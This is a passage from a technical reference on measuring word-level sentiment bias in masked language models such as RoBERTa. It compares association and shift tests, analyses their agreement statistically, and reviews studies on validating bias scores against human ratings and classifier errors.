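*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a small example of probabilities that no joint distribution can produce. In the example, a sentence has two words, each either "yes" or "no". A model gives the second word a 90% chance of being "yes" and, if it is, gives the first word a 90% chance too, so "yes yes" has a probability of 0.81. But the same model also gives the first word a 10% chance of being "yes" and, if it is, gives the second word a 10% chance, which makes the probability of "yes yes" 0.01.

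A masked language model can make this mistake because it produces more probabilities than a joint distribution needs. Young, Chen and You (2023) count them in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a text of $L$ tokens, a joint distribution has $V^L - 1$ free numbers, while the predictions for single blanks have $L(V^L - V^{L-1})$. For the two-word sentence, the joint distribution has three and the predictions have four. For a text of ten tokens and RoBERTa's vocabulary, the predictions have about ten times as many as a joint distribution needs (this reference's own calculation). Nothing in the training forces these numbers to be consistent with each other. A model that generates text from left to right has only as many free numbers as a joint distribution needs, so its predictions can't contradict each other in this way.

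To measure how large the contradictions are, Young and colleagues collected 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", with each pair in a set placed in the same sentence. If the probabilities are consistent, one can calculate any of the eight in a set from the other seven. The calculated value differed from the model's own by 0.836 on the logarithmic scale for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large, so one was typically more than twice the other.

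*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports contradictions of similar size, found with a "rectangle test". The test changes two words in a text, one after the other, and adds the logarithms of the probability ratios for the two changes. It then makes the same changes in the opposite order. If the probabilities come from one joint distribution, both orders give the same total. In 300 trials per model, the average difference between the totals was 0.705 for RoBERTa-base, 0.735 for RoBERTa-large and 0.753 for the newer ModernBERT-base. For GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, the difference is exactly zero.

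The rectangle test can also compare the association and shift tests directly. Put "plight" or a control word such as "bucket" in one place, and "great" or "terrible" in the other. The difference between the two routes is then

$$\delta = \log \frac{p(\text{great} \mid \text{plight})\; p(\text{terrible} \mid \text{bucket})}{p(\text{terrible} \mid \text{plight})\; p(\text{great} \mid \text{bucket})} - \log \frac{p(\text{plight} \mid \text{great})\; p(\text{bucket} \mid \text{terrible})}{p(\text{bucket} \mid \text{great})\; p(\text{plight} \mid \text{terrible})}$$

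The first logarithm is the effect of "plight" on the label relative to that of "bucket", and the second is the association of "plight" with "great", also relative to that of "bucket". So $\delta$ is the shift result minus the association result (this reference's own derivation). Computing $\delta$ takes four runs of the model per review. Because the word stays in one place, $\delta$ isolates the disagreement that comes from inconsistent probabilities.

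An inconsistency of 0.7 could hide the whole effect for a word that is twice as probable with "terrible" as with "great", because that word's log ratio is only 0.69. But Sana and colleagues averaged the absolute differences. If the signs are kept, positive and negative differences may largely cancel out over 4,000 reviews. Their result therefore explains how the tests can disagree about a word in a single review, but not how often they disagree on average.

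### The word has a different role in each test

The word's position probably matters more. In the association test, the word completes "It was ..." and describes the product. In the shift test, it comes at the end of the review, outside any sentence, and a different word describes the product.

"Sleepy", for example, is a complaint about a film in "It was sleepy", but not when it's repeated five times after a good review. Among the words that Garg and colleagues print, the association test flags "sleepy" as negative in three of the four models, but none of their lists of the ten most negative words in the shift test includes it.

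"Cheese" is a more important case because it is one of the association test's most consistent results. It is on that test's printed negative lists for all four models, but on none of the shift test's twelve negative top-ten lists (these counts are this reference's own). It may still count as slightly negative on the shift test, because the paper prints only the strongest words. "Speculation" is better supported because it is on the association test's printed lists for all four models and in the shift test's top ten for both versions of RoBERTa-base.

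### How much overlap would luck produce?

Garg and colleagues report that the two tests share 70% of the negative words and 100% of the positive ones. According to a footnote, they pooled the words from all the models before comparing the tests. A word can therefore count as shared even if the tests don't agree on it in any single model, for example if the association test flags it only in RoBERTa-base and the shift test flags it only in RoBERTa-large. Pooling can also put the same word in both the negative and positive lists. With five copies, the shift test ranks "systematic" among the ten most negative words for RoBERTa-large and among the ten most positive for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base.

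Two lists of words also overlap by luck, and the longer they are, the more they overlap. For RoBERTa-base, the association test flags 68 words as negative at $m = 0.5$, and the shift test classes 124 as negative with five copies. If the two lists had nothing to do with each other, they would still be expected to share

$$\frac{68 \times 124}{400} \approx 21 \text{ words}$$

That is 31% of the association test's negative words. Random lists of these lengths would usually share between 14 and 28 words, so only a larger overlap would be good evidence of agreement (this reference's own calculations). The paper doesn't give the overlap for this model.

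Chance alone produces many more matches with the pooled lists. The four negative lists from the shift test together have about 466 entries. If 56.8% of the words are on at least two of the lists, as Garg and colleagues report, the pooled list has between 193 and 297 different words. A word picked at random would be on the pooled list 48% to 74% of the time (this reference's own calculation, for five copies). The reported 70% could therefore be well above chance or no better than it.

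The full agreement on positive words is even less informative. Over all four models, the association test flags only 12 different words as positive at $m = 0.5$, including "shone", "modular" and "touch". The shift test classes 44.5% to 63.2% of the neutral words as positive, depending on the model. If the shift test's four lists of positive words were independent, together they would cover about 95% of the 400 words, and 12 words picked at random would all be covered 55% of the time (this reference's own calculation).

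The positive words are another reason to check the reported percentages. Garg and colleagues write that 5 of the association test's 12 positive words (41.66%) are common to at least two models, but their table contains only three such words: "shone", "embodiment" and "Indeed".

### Agreement beyond luck

Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct agreement for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed share of words on which the tests agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by luck, then

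$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. As an example, suppose that the 70% overlap held within RoBERTa-base:

| | Shift: negative | Shift: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: negative | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Association: not negative | 76 | 256 | 332 |
| Total | 124 | 276 | 400 |

The tests agree on 48 + 256 = 304 words, or 76%. They would agree on 62.5% by chance, mostly because both leave many words off their negative lists. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.36 (this reference's own calculation), far less impressive than 70% or 76%.

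*High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that kappa can be misleadingly low when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of the cases, and suggests a statistic called Gwet's AC1 instead. That warning applies here, because 83% of the words are not negative in the association test and 69% are not negative in the shift test. But AC1 would be a poor replacement. If both tests flagged the same 21 words as negative, the number expected by chance, kappa would be 0, as it should be, but AC1 would be 0.41 (this reference's own calculation). The many words that neither test flags raise AC1, and they aren't the agreement of interest.

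Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa values from different studies aren't comparable and advise reporting at least two measures. For the two sentiment tests, the raw table of counts should be one of them, because readers can calculate any other measure from it.

The tests also flag very different numbers of words, which limits how far they can agree. For RoBERTa-base, the association test leaves 329 words unflagged and the shift test leaves 48, so the tests must disagree about most of the list whatever the words mean. The highest possible kappa across all three outcomes (positive, negative and no flag) is therefore only 0.17, by this reference's own calculation.

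### Compare ranks instead of flags

A rank correlation avoids thresholds altogether. One ranks all 400 words from most negative to most positive in each test and calculates how similar the two orders are. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and there are $n$ words without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For five words with the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the other, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. With 400 words, even a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant (this reference's own calculations), so the size of the correlation matters more than the p-value. Adding the same amount to every word's score doesn't affect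 the ranks.

The correlation also depends on how reliable each test is. To measure this, a researcher can split the reviews into two random halves, run each test on both halves and correlate its two sets of scores. If this gives 0.8 for one test and 0.5 for the other, random error alone would limit the expected correlation between the tests on half the reviews to about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.63$. A correlation of 0.5 between the tests would then be strong agreement.

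Users often care most about the strongest words, and the overlap between the two tests' top $k$ words is easier to understand for these. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses this measure to compare methods that explain a model's predictions, and points out that the overlap is always complete when $k$ covers the whole list. This nearly happened with the pooled positive words. With $k = 50$, chance alone gives an overlap of 12.5% (this reference's own calculation). *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists a stricter version that counts a shared item only if both methods give it the same sign, which would exclude a word that is strongly positive in one test and strongly negative in the other.

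### The top and bottom 50 words

Garg and colleagues ranked the shift test's negative words for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base by strength score. The association test also flagged 38 of the top 50 words, but only 28 of the bottom 50.

This is the paper's best evidence that the tests agree, because the ranking comes from a single model. The association test flags 145 words as negative for that model at $m = 0.5$, so a random group of 50 would contain about 18 of them. Both groups contain well over that. The paper doesn't say whether Garg and colleagues used this list or the pooled one, which has between 173 and 249 words. With the pooled list, a random group would contain 22 to 31 flagged words, and only the top group would have more than expected by chance (this reference's own calculations).

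It also doesn't state how many copies of the word the selection is based on, which affects what "bottom 50" means. With five copies, the shift test classes only about 70 words as negative for this model. A top 50 and a bottom 50 drawn from 70 words share at least 30, so the bottom group would include many fairly strong words. The difference between 38 and 28 would then come entirely from the 20 or so words in each group that the other lacks. With 15 copies there are 120 negative words, so the groups need not overlap, but the difference is borderline, with a p-value of about 6% in an exact test (this reference's own calculations).

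The higher agreement at the top suggests that a large strength score is less likely to be noise. Garg and colleagues go further and write that it "proves the effectiveness of the measurement", but the tests can also agree because the human label is wrong. This is probably the case for "deadly", which is negative in both tests for both pretrained models.

### "Familiar" gets opposite results

The two tests can give opposite results for the same word. For the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, "familiar" is negative in the association test at $m = 0.5$ and comes first in the printed list. In the shift test on the same model, "familiar" is the most positive of all 400 neutral words with 5, 10 and 15 copies.

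The role "familiar" plays in a sentence can explain both results. A bored viewer might write "It was familiar" about a plot, so the word fits the blank after a bad review. Elsewhere, "familiar" often describes something people recognize and like, such as a familiar face, and five copies at the end of a review may bring out that sense. This is a guess, but a researcher can test it by masking "familiar" in real reviews and comparing those where it follows "was" with those where it comes before a noun.

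The two tests also give opposite results for "vanilla", though on different models. The association test flags it as negative in both versions of RoBERTa-base, presumably because "vanilla" can mean dull. The shift test puts it among the ten most positive words for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at all three repetition counts. "Chocolate" is in the same top ten with 5 and 10 copies, which suggests that the model treats the repeated "vanilla" as a flavour. Averaging the two tests would give "vanilla" a nearly neutral score and hide both senses.

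### Other bias tests disagree too

Researchers who measure social bias have also found that their tests disagree. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) compared tests that score the text a model writes about different groups of people. Across ten models, the correlation between tests was only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. They argue that tests of the same bias should correlate at least somewhat, and trace the disagreement to six causes, including the wording of the prompts, the groups each test covers and how each test turns text into a score.

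They had other language models paraphrase the prompts, then kept the combinations that made the tests agree best. The correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.98. But searching many combinations for a high correlation across ten models will find one even if the tests measure different things, so these correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. It would be better to fix the prompts before comparing the association and shift tests, and then report the resulting agreement.

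More generally, what a model associates with a word doesn't always predict what it does. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no reliable correlation between bias inside a model and bias in its applications. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), all 24 models associated altruism with positive words, but the strength of the association didn't predict how often they made altruistic choices. That experiment is weak evidence, because ten of the 24 models scored between 0.9 and the highest result of 0.998, which left little variation, and 24 models are too few to detect a correlation below about 0.5.

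### How the fine-tuned models were trained

Garg and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning, the extra training on sentiment examples, can increase a model's bias. They used prompt-based fine-tuning, following Gao and colleagues. The method keeps the prompt "It was [MASK]." and the label words "great" and "terrible", and adjusts the model until the correct label word is more probable than the other one. For a positive review, training reduces the loss

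$$-\log \frac{p(\text{great})}{p(\text{great}) + p(\text{terrible})}$$

During training, each review also comes with two demonstrations, one positive and one negative example with the blank already filled in. Training on 16 examples per class without demonstrations raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on SST-2 from 83.6% to 92.7%. With demonstrations, the accuracy was 92.6%.

The loss contains only the two label words, as *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) also describes for this type of training. The probabilities of "cheese" and the other neutral words change as a side effect. To reduce the loss on a positive review, training pushes the vector $\mathbf{h}$ for the blank in the direction $\mathbf{w}_{\text{great}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{terrible}}$, and on a negative review it pushes the other way. If $\mathbf{h}$ moves by $a$ times this difference in each case, the gap between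 a word's average scores after good and bad reviews changes by

$$2a \, \mathbf{w}_v \cdot (\mathbf{w}_{\text{great}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{terrible}})$$

A word whose vector is slightly closer to "terrible" than to "great" therefore becomes more strongly associated with bad reviews, even if it never appears in the training examples. This derivation is our own and ignores changes to the rest of the model. Fine-tuning could plausibly enlarge small existing biases in this way.

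Garg and colleagues don't report how many examples they trained on. They processed two at a time, and each pass through the data took about 30 minutes. With 32 examples, a pass would have only 16 steps and should take seconds, so they probably used far more. They also don't mention repeating the training, although results can vary a lot with the choice of examples. When Gao and colleagues swapped the label words, so that the model had to learn "terrible" for positive reviews, accuracy averaged 83.2% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. If a few examples can reverse how a model uses "terrible", one training run per model is weak evidence about a word like "cheese".

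### Does fine-tuning increase bias?

The two tests give different answers. The table shows the share of neutral words with any positive or negative result, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Association, $m = 0.5$ | Shift, $K = 5$ | Shift, $K = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 17.8% → 38.0% | 88.0% → 62.1% | 93.7% → 75.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.8% → 30.8% | 86.4% → 89.3% | 81.5% → 88.8% |

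In the association test, the number of flagged words more than doubles for both models, although the rise for RoBERTa-large is 141%, not the reported 268%. In the shift test, the share of flagged words falls by about a quarter for RoBERTa-base with five copies and hardly changes for RoBERTa-large. The paper bases its conclusion on the association test and doesn't mention the drop in the shift test.

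The drop doesn't prove that fine-tuning made RoBERTa-base less biased either. A fine-tuned model is usually more confident, so its predictions flip less often and more words show no net change. The results for RoBERTa-large hide a large change in direction. With five copies, the negative share rises from 23.17% to 44.8%, while the positive share falls from 63.2% to 44.5%. If fine-tuning reduced a positive baseline shift, many words would move from positive to negative without any change in their own effects.

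The strength scores for RoBERTa-base can also be compared, once the mislabelled lists are matched to the pretrained model. By this reference's own calculations, the ten most negative words average −17.3 before fine-tuning and −12.3 afterwards, while the ten most positive average 11.0 before and 11.1 afterwards. These scores also depend on how many labels flip, so greater confidence could explain part of the change, but they don't support the claim that bias increased.

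Fine-tuning changes which words have a lean. "Notion" has a strength score of only 0.06 in the pretrained RoBERTa-base, among the closest to zero, but is one of the ten most negative words in the fine-tuned version with five copies. "Deadly", "judgement", "glare" and "appeal" are in the top ten before and after fine-tuning. This overlap fits *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), which compared 63 sentiment classifiers and concluded that their gender biases came more from the pretrained models than from training for the task.

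A better experiment would fine-tune each model several times on different examples, include control texts, and compare the mean change in the margin for each word. It would also report how much the margins of the original reviews grew, so that readers could distinguish a stronger bias from a more confident model.

### Which test to use

The shift test is better for checking a sentiment classifier, because the classifier takes a customer's words as input. It also works for verbs, names and words of several tokens. The association test is better for studying what a masked model has learned about the language of reviews. It also takes far less compute, so it can be used to screen thousands of single-token words and select a few hundred for the shift test. Screening will miss words such as "plight" if they rarely follow "It was", so a random sample of the unflagged words should go through the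 shift test too.

When a study has results from both tests, with normalized probabilities in one and controls in the other, comparing them can help researchers decide what to check next. The table uses negative results, but the same reasoning applies to positive ones.

| Association test | Shift test | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | The model treats the word as negative in both roles | Is the human label right? |
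| Negative | No lean | Reviewers use the word in complaints, or bad reviews cover different subjects | Repeat the test on each source of reviews |
| No lean | Negative | The word doesn't fit the blank, or repetition causes the effect | Use one copy, or replace a word in a real sentence |
| Negative | Positive | The word has different senses in the two places | Read reviews that contain the word |

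Agreement between the tests is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. Both tests use the same model, prompt and 4,000 reviews, so a fault in any of these can affect both results. If the tests also agree with a different prompt and new reviews, sentiment bias in the model is a much more likely explanation.

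## Check the scores against human ratings and real errors

Even when the two tests agree, a bias score needs to pass two more checks. It should correlate with human ratings of the words' valence, and it should predict which words in ordinary text lead a classifier to a wrong label.

### Compare the scores with human valence

ValNorm, the 2021 method of Toney-Wails and Caliskan, is a simple version of the first check. As mentioned earlier, its scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.88 with students' ratings of 399 words. Human ratings agree even more closely with each other. Mean ratings from three separate studies correlate at 0.97 or more on the 381 words they share.

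The method also worked in six other languages, with correlations from 0.73 in Turkish to 0.85 in Chinese and Portuguese. Correlations were 0.75 to 0.82 with word vectors from English texts of each decade between 1800 and 1990. Cutting a collection of film subtitles to a tenth of its size lowered the correlation by only about 0.04. Valence is evidently easy to recover from text, so a sentiment score that barely correlates with it is probably faulty.

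*VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) extended the check from fixed word vectors to models whose vectors depend on context, mainly GPT-2. Each layer of such a model computes a new vector for every token. Wolfe and Caliskan put each rated word in four kinds of context and calculated the correlation at every layer. The table shows the results for the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers.

| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, corrected |
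|---|---|---|---|
| Random Reddit text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| "This is ..." | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| A sentence that matches the word's valence | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| A sentence that clashes with it | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

At layer 8, the first, second and fourth contexts gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, so the vectors mostly reflected the word itself. In later layers, the surrounding sentence had more influence. The collapse at layer 12 had a different cause. Eight of the 768 numbers in each vector accounted for more than 80% of its length and had little to do with the word's meaning. Removing the eight directions in which the vectors varied most restored much of the correlation.

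The third row is weaker evidence than it seems because Wolfe and Caliskan chose the sentence for each word according to the word's human rating. The highest-rated words, for example, went into "It is very pleasant to think of ...". The sentences alone could therefore produce a high correlation, even if the words had no effect on the model's scores. "This is ..." is a fairer test because every word gets the same context.

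Among words from the Warriner norms, the correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.46 in layer 8 for words split into several tokens, while one-token words reached 0.70 in the first layer. Splitting may not be the cause of this gap, because rare words are more likely to be split and the experiment didn't control for frequency. A study that runs the shift test on both kinds of word should report the correlation separately for each.

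### RoBERTa does worse than other models

A 2023 follow-up, *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan), gives layer-by-layer results for RoBERTa-base. It uses a simple classifier trained to separate the vectors of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The classifier finds a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, and a word's position along it is its valence score. This table gives the correlations between the valence scores and the students' ratings of 399 words.

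| Model | Learned direction, best layer | Learned direction, top layer | Cosine similarity, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| T5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| XLNet | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The learned direction beats cosine similarity in the top layer of every model, without the correction that GPT-2 needed in 2022. RoBERTa has the lowest figures in all three columns. This may be partly because each word was entered on its own, which is unusual input for a model that was trained on long passages.

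These findings show that a good result for one model or layer can't be assumed to hold for another, so anyone studying RoBERTa has to calculate the correlation for their own scores. The findings don't validate or refute the association test, because they concern the vector of a word that is in the input, whereas the test uses the probability of a word that isn't.

### Neutral words are harder than "love" and "murder"

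Most of the students' 399 words are very pleasant or very unpleasant, as Wolfe and Caliskan point out. A score can separate "love" from "murder" and still be poor at separating "bread" from "cheese". If the correlation is $r$ over all the words, and a narrower group has only a fraction $u$ of their spread in ratings, the expected correlation within the group is

$$r_u = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

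If the correlation over the whole list is $r = 0.88$, it drops to 0.35 within a group that has a fifth of the spread (this reference's own calculation, assuming a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter everywhere). A high correlation over the whole list is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a high correlation within a group.

A better use of the rated words is to work out what score a word ought to get. One fits a line to the scores $s$ and human ratings $v$ of several hundred words that aren't under test. The bias of a tested word $w$ is then its distance from the line:

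$$b_w = s_w - (\alpha + \beta v_w)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, the line predicts a score equal to the rating, with both on a scale from −1 to 1. "Deadly" has a rating of −0.8 and a score of −0.9, so its bias is only −0.1. "Cheese" has a rating of 0.3 and a score of −0.4, so its bias is −0.7. This method largely solves the problem of words wrongly labelled neutral, because it needs no neutral label.

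Some of the distance from the line is measurement error, so not every distance is a bias. With a correlation of 0.88, the typical distance is 0.47 standard deviations of the scores (this reference's own calculation).

### Models often misread neutral posts

The second check is for mistakes on real text. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) collected 7,323 tweets from SemEval-2017 and 12,748 comments from the emotion dataset GoEmotions, all of which human annotators had labelled neutral. They asked five language models whether each text was negative, neutral or positive, and averaged the results over six prompts that varied the wording and the order of the labels.

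The comparison model was RoBERTa fine-tuned on SemEval-2017. The table shows the percentage of neutral texts that each model labelled positive, followed by the percentage it labelled negative.

| Model | SemEval-2017 | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SemEval-2017 | 14.3 / 13.0 | 14.0 / 43.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 / 33.3 | 17.1 / 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 / 26.5 | 26.1 / 52.0 |
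| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 / 39.1 | 10.6 / 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 / 21.9 | 32.8 / 42.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 / 35.5 | 25.8 / 60.4 |

On SemEval-2017, the five language models misclassified between 62.5% and 90.2% of the neutral posts, while RoBERTa misclassified 27.3%. Picking one of the three labels at random would give an error rate of 66.7%, so only GPT-4 Turbo of the five did better than chance. This suggests that the models tended not to label posts neutral, whatever words the posts contained, which is a different problem from a bias about single words such as "cheese" or "Monday".

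Chen and colleagues write that all five models tended towards positive on SemEval-2017, but GPT-4 Turbo's errors were slightly more often negative. Their figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. In a separate test on 3,000 posts, Llama 3 had an F1 score of 0.59 for neutral posts. Even if every post it called neutral was neutral, Llama 3 would have had to recognize at least 42% of the neutral posts to get that score (this reference's own calculation), compared with 24% in the main experiment. The two tests must have differed in the model version, the prompt or some other setting.

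RoBERTa's error rate doubled to 57.2% on GoEmotions, while a BERT model fine-tuned on GoEmotions got 21% wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hides biases from pretraining, and that these biases reappear when the text changes. A simpler explanation is that the two groups of annotators may have had different standards for "neutral", and RoBERTa learned only one of them. In the neutral GoEmotions comments, 3.0% of the words express negative emotion, about twice the share in the neutral SemEval posts.

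The models are also old (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2022 to 2024), and the open ones are small, with at most eight billion parameters. The 2026 study of French and Japanese reviews tested newer models but included no neutral reviews, so it doesn't show whether those models still have this weakness.

### Do particular words cause the errors?

To connect the errors with words, Chen and colleagues used LIWC2015, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, work and leisure. For each category they did the following:

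1. Calculate the percentage of words in each neutral text that belong to the category, and leave out texts with none.
2. Sort the texts into up to 50 groups by this percentage, and drop groups of fewer than ten.
3. Calculate the model's error rate in each group and assign that rate to every text in it.
4. Correlate the percentages with the assigned error rates.

Many of the correlations were above 0.6, the study's threshold for a strong correlation. Gemma more often mislabelled texts as positive when they had more leisure words (0.74), and DeepSeek more often mislabelled texts as negative when they had more work words (0.77). Some results depended on the dataset. When texts had more religious words, Gemma made more negative errors on SemEval-2017 (0.34) but fewer on GoEmotions (−0.58).

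The third step inflates these figures. It replaces each text's outcome, misread or not, with the group's average error rate, which removes most of the variation that words can't explain. For example, if four groups of equal size have 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% work words and error rates of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, the share of work words has a correlation of 1 with the group rates but only 0.12 with the actual errors (this reference's own calculation). A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that work words account for most of DeepSeek's errors.

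The significance tests treat thousands of texts as separate observations even though the texts share at most 50 error rates, which makes the p-values too small. The study also has 576 combinations of category, direction, model and dataset. Even with correct p-values, about 29 combinations would pass at the 5% level by chance (this reference's calculation).

Chen and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish a cause. For example, words about work may appear in complaints about long shifts, where some other phrase causes the model's error. Several of the categories also consist of emotional words, so they provide no evidence about neutral ones. The study is good evidence that these models misread neutral text, but weaker evidence that single words cause the errors.

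### Swap one word and keep the review

Changing only the words of interest gives better evidence that they cause a difference in scores. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan made a male and a female version of each IMDB test review by swapping terms such as "he" and "she". They ran both versions through 63 sentiment classifiers built from seven pretrained models. They measured each classifier's bias as the mean difference between its scores for the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

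The difference was statistically significant for 57 of the classifiers; 41 of these gave the male versions higher scores, and 16 gave the female versions higher scores. The paper's conclusion that all the classifiers were significantly biased overstates this result.

The differences were also tiny. With the original training reviews and the longest list of gender terms, the classifier based on RoBERTa-base scored the male versions 0.002 higher on average. By this reference's own calculation, a shift of that size would change the label of about two reviews in a thousand if the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such a small difference can be statistically significant because the test set has 25,000 reviews.

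Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias comes from the pretrained models, because changing the gender terms in the training reviews had no considerable effect. Their results for RoBERTa-base don't fit this conclusion. With the original reviews, the mean difference was 0.0016 to 0.0020, depending on the list of terms. Removing the terms from the training data cut it to between 0.0007 and 0.0010, and training on male and female versions of every review brought it within 0.0002 of zero. The mean absolute difference changed much less. So the training data seem to have affected the classifier's overall preference for one gender more than the size of the differences in individual reviews.

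### Do measurements inside a model predict its behaviour?

Researchers disagree about whether measurements inside a model, such as the probabilities in the association test, predict how the model behaves in use. Most of the evidence concerns social groups, but the same doubt applies to other words, such as "cheese".

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on hundreds of trained models. They raised or lowered the bias of word vectors, measured it with WEAT, and used the vectors to train systems that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. They then compared the WEAT results with the gaps in each system's accuracy between groups.

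No correlation held across all conditions. The clearest correlation was a moderate one for pronouns when the vectors came from the program word2vec, but it disappeared when they came from another program, fastText. For Spanish hate speech, there was no overall positive correlation. The choice of program could also reverse a gap in precision. Before any adjustment, the English hate speech detector was 10 points more precise on abuse of men than on abuse of women with fastText, but 4 points less precise with word2vec.

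Later studies trace part of the disagreement to mismatched materials. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the pronoun systems had a gap of about 0.1 in F1. The choice of text also matters for newer models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in use when both came from the same dataset. The correlation almost disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the internal measure came from a different dataset.

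*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) is the most relevant study here because it used RoBERTa-base and a test much like the association test. The model predicted the masked word in sentences that describe people by identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and end in "is [MASK]". A second model scored the sentiment of its 20 most likely words. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments and counted how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention each of 50 identity terms.

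Terms with more negative completions had more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.59. With 50 terms, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.37 to 0.75 (this reference's own calculation). But the fine-tuning data explained more of the difference between terms. A rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment (one standard deviation) went with a 3.7% higher rate of false alarms, while a 10% rise in the toxic share of a term's mentions in the training comments went with a 6.3% higher rate.

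Steed and colleagues also altered the pretrained model, for example by adding random noise to its word vectors. This greatly changed the internal scores but had little effect on the classifier's biases. A score can therefore help find words that will cause trouble, even if correcting the score wouldn't remove the trouble. Rebalancing the training data hardly changed the biases of the pretrained RoBERTa either.

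Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about fixing a model before fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they found that an earlier round of training designed to reduce bias can help in later tasks. This training changes much more of the model than adjusting its word vectors does, which may explain the different result.

The link may also be stronger when users prompt a model without fine-tuning it. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, since some studies found weak correlations after fine-tuning and others found stronger ones with prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier work used different metrics inside and outside the model, which could explain a missing correlation. Using one metric for both, it found that biases can carry over to tasks. Hodel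 and colleagues reported that RPAM scores match a model's own ratings, which also suggests a link.

On this evidence, the association test is a reasonable way to look for problems in an unmodified RoBERTa with the same prompt and similar reviews. Using its scores to predict errors in a fine-tuned classifier or on another kind of text is much riskier. The shift test's scores also need checking, because the test adds five copies of a word such as "plight" to the end of a review, and customers don't write that way. Even tests of ordinary outputs can disagree. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten such tests on ten leading models and found that the tests ranked the models differently.

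### A decisive check

The direct way to settle the matter for word-level bias is to predict errors from the two tests and then look for them in natural sentences:

1. Score several hundred words with both tests, using normalized probabilities and control texts. Fix the scores before going on.
2. Pick words from the whole range, including some on which the tests disagree. Give each word a control of the same kind and similar frequency and valence, such as "bread" for "cheese".
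3. Collect real sentences that contain either word and still make sense after a swap, such as "The cheese is in the second aisle." Keep both versions.
4. Have at least three people rate each version, without seeing any scores. Drop the pair unless they find both versions neutral.
5. Run the classifier on both versions and record the labels and margins.

The usual prompt allows only the answers "great" and "terrible", so it gets every neutral sentence wrong. One solution is to count a sentence as neutral when its margin is close to the model's typical margin for neutral text. The researcher chooses the limits using a separate set of sentences, some neutral and some with clear opinions. A classifier with three labels doesn't need this step.

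For $n$ pairs of sentences, the observed effect of a word is the mean difference between the two margins:

$$E_w = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( M(x_i \text{ with } w) - M(x_i \text{ with its control}) \big)$$

The predicted effect is the word's test score minus its control's score. McNemar's test can show whether the word also causes more wrong labels than its control. If 30 sentences are wrongly labeled negative only with "cheese" and 12 only with "bread", $z$ is 2.8, which is significant if only one word is tested but not after a Bonferroni correction for 400 words.

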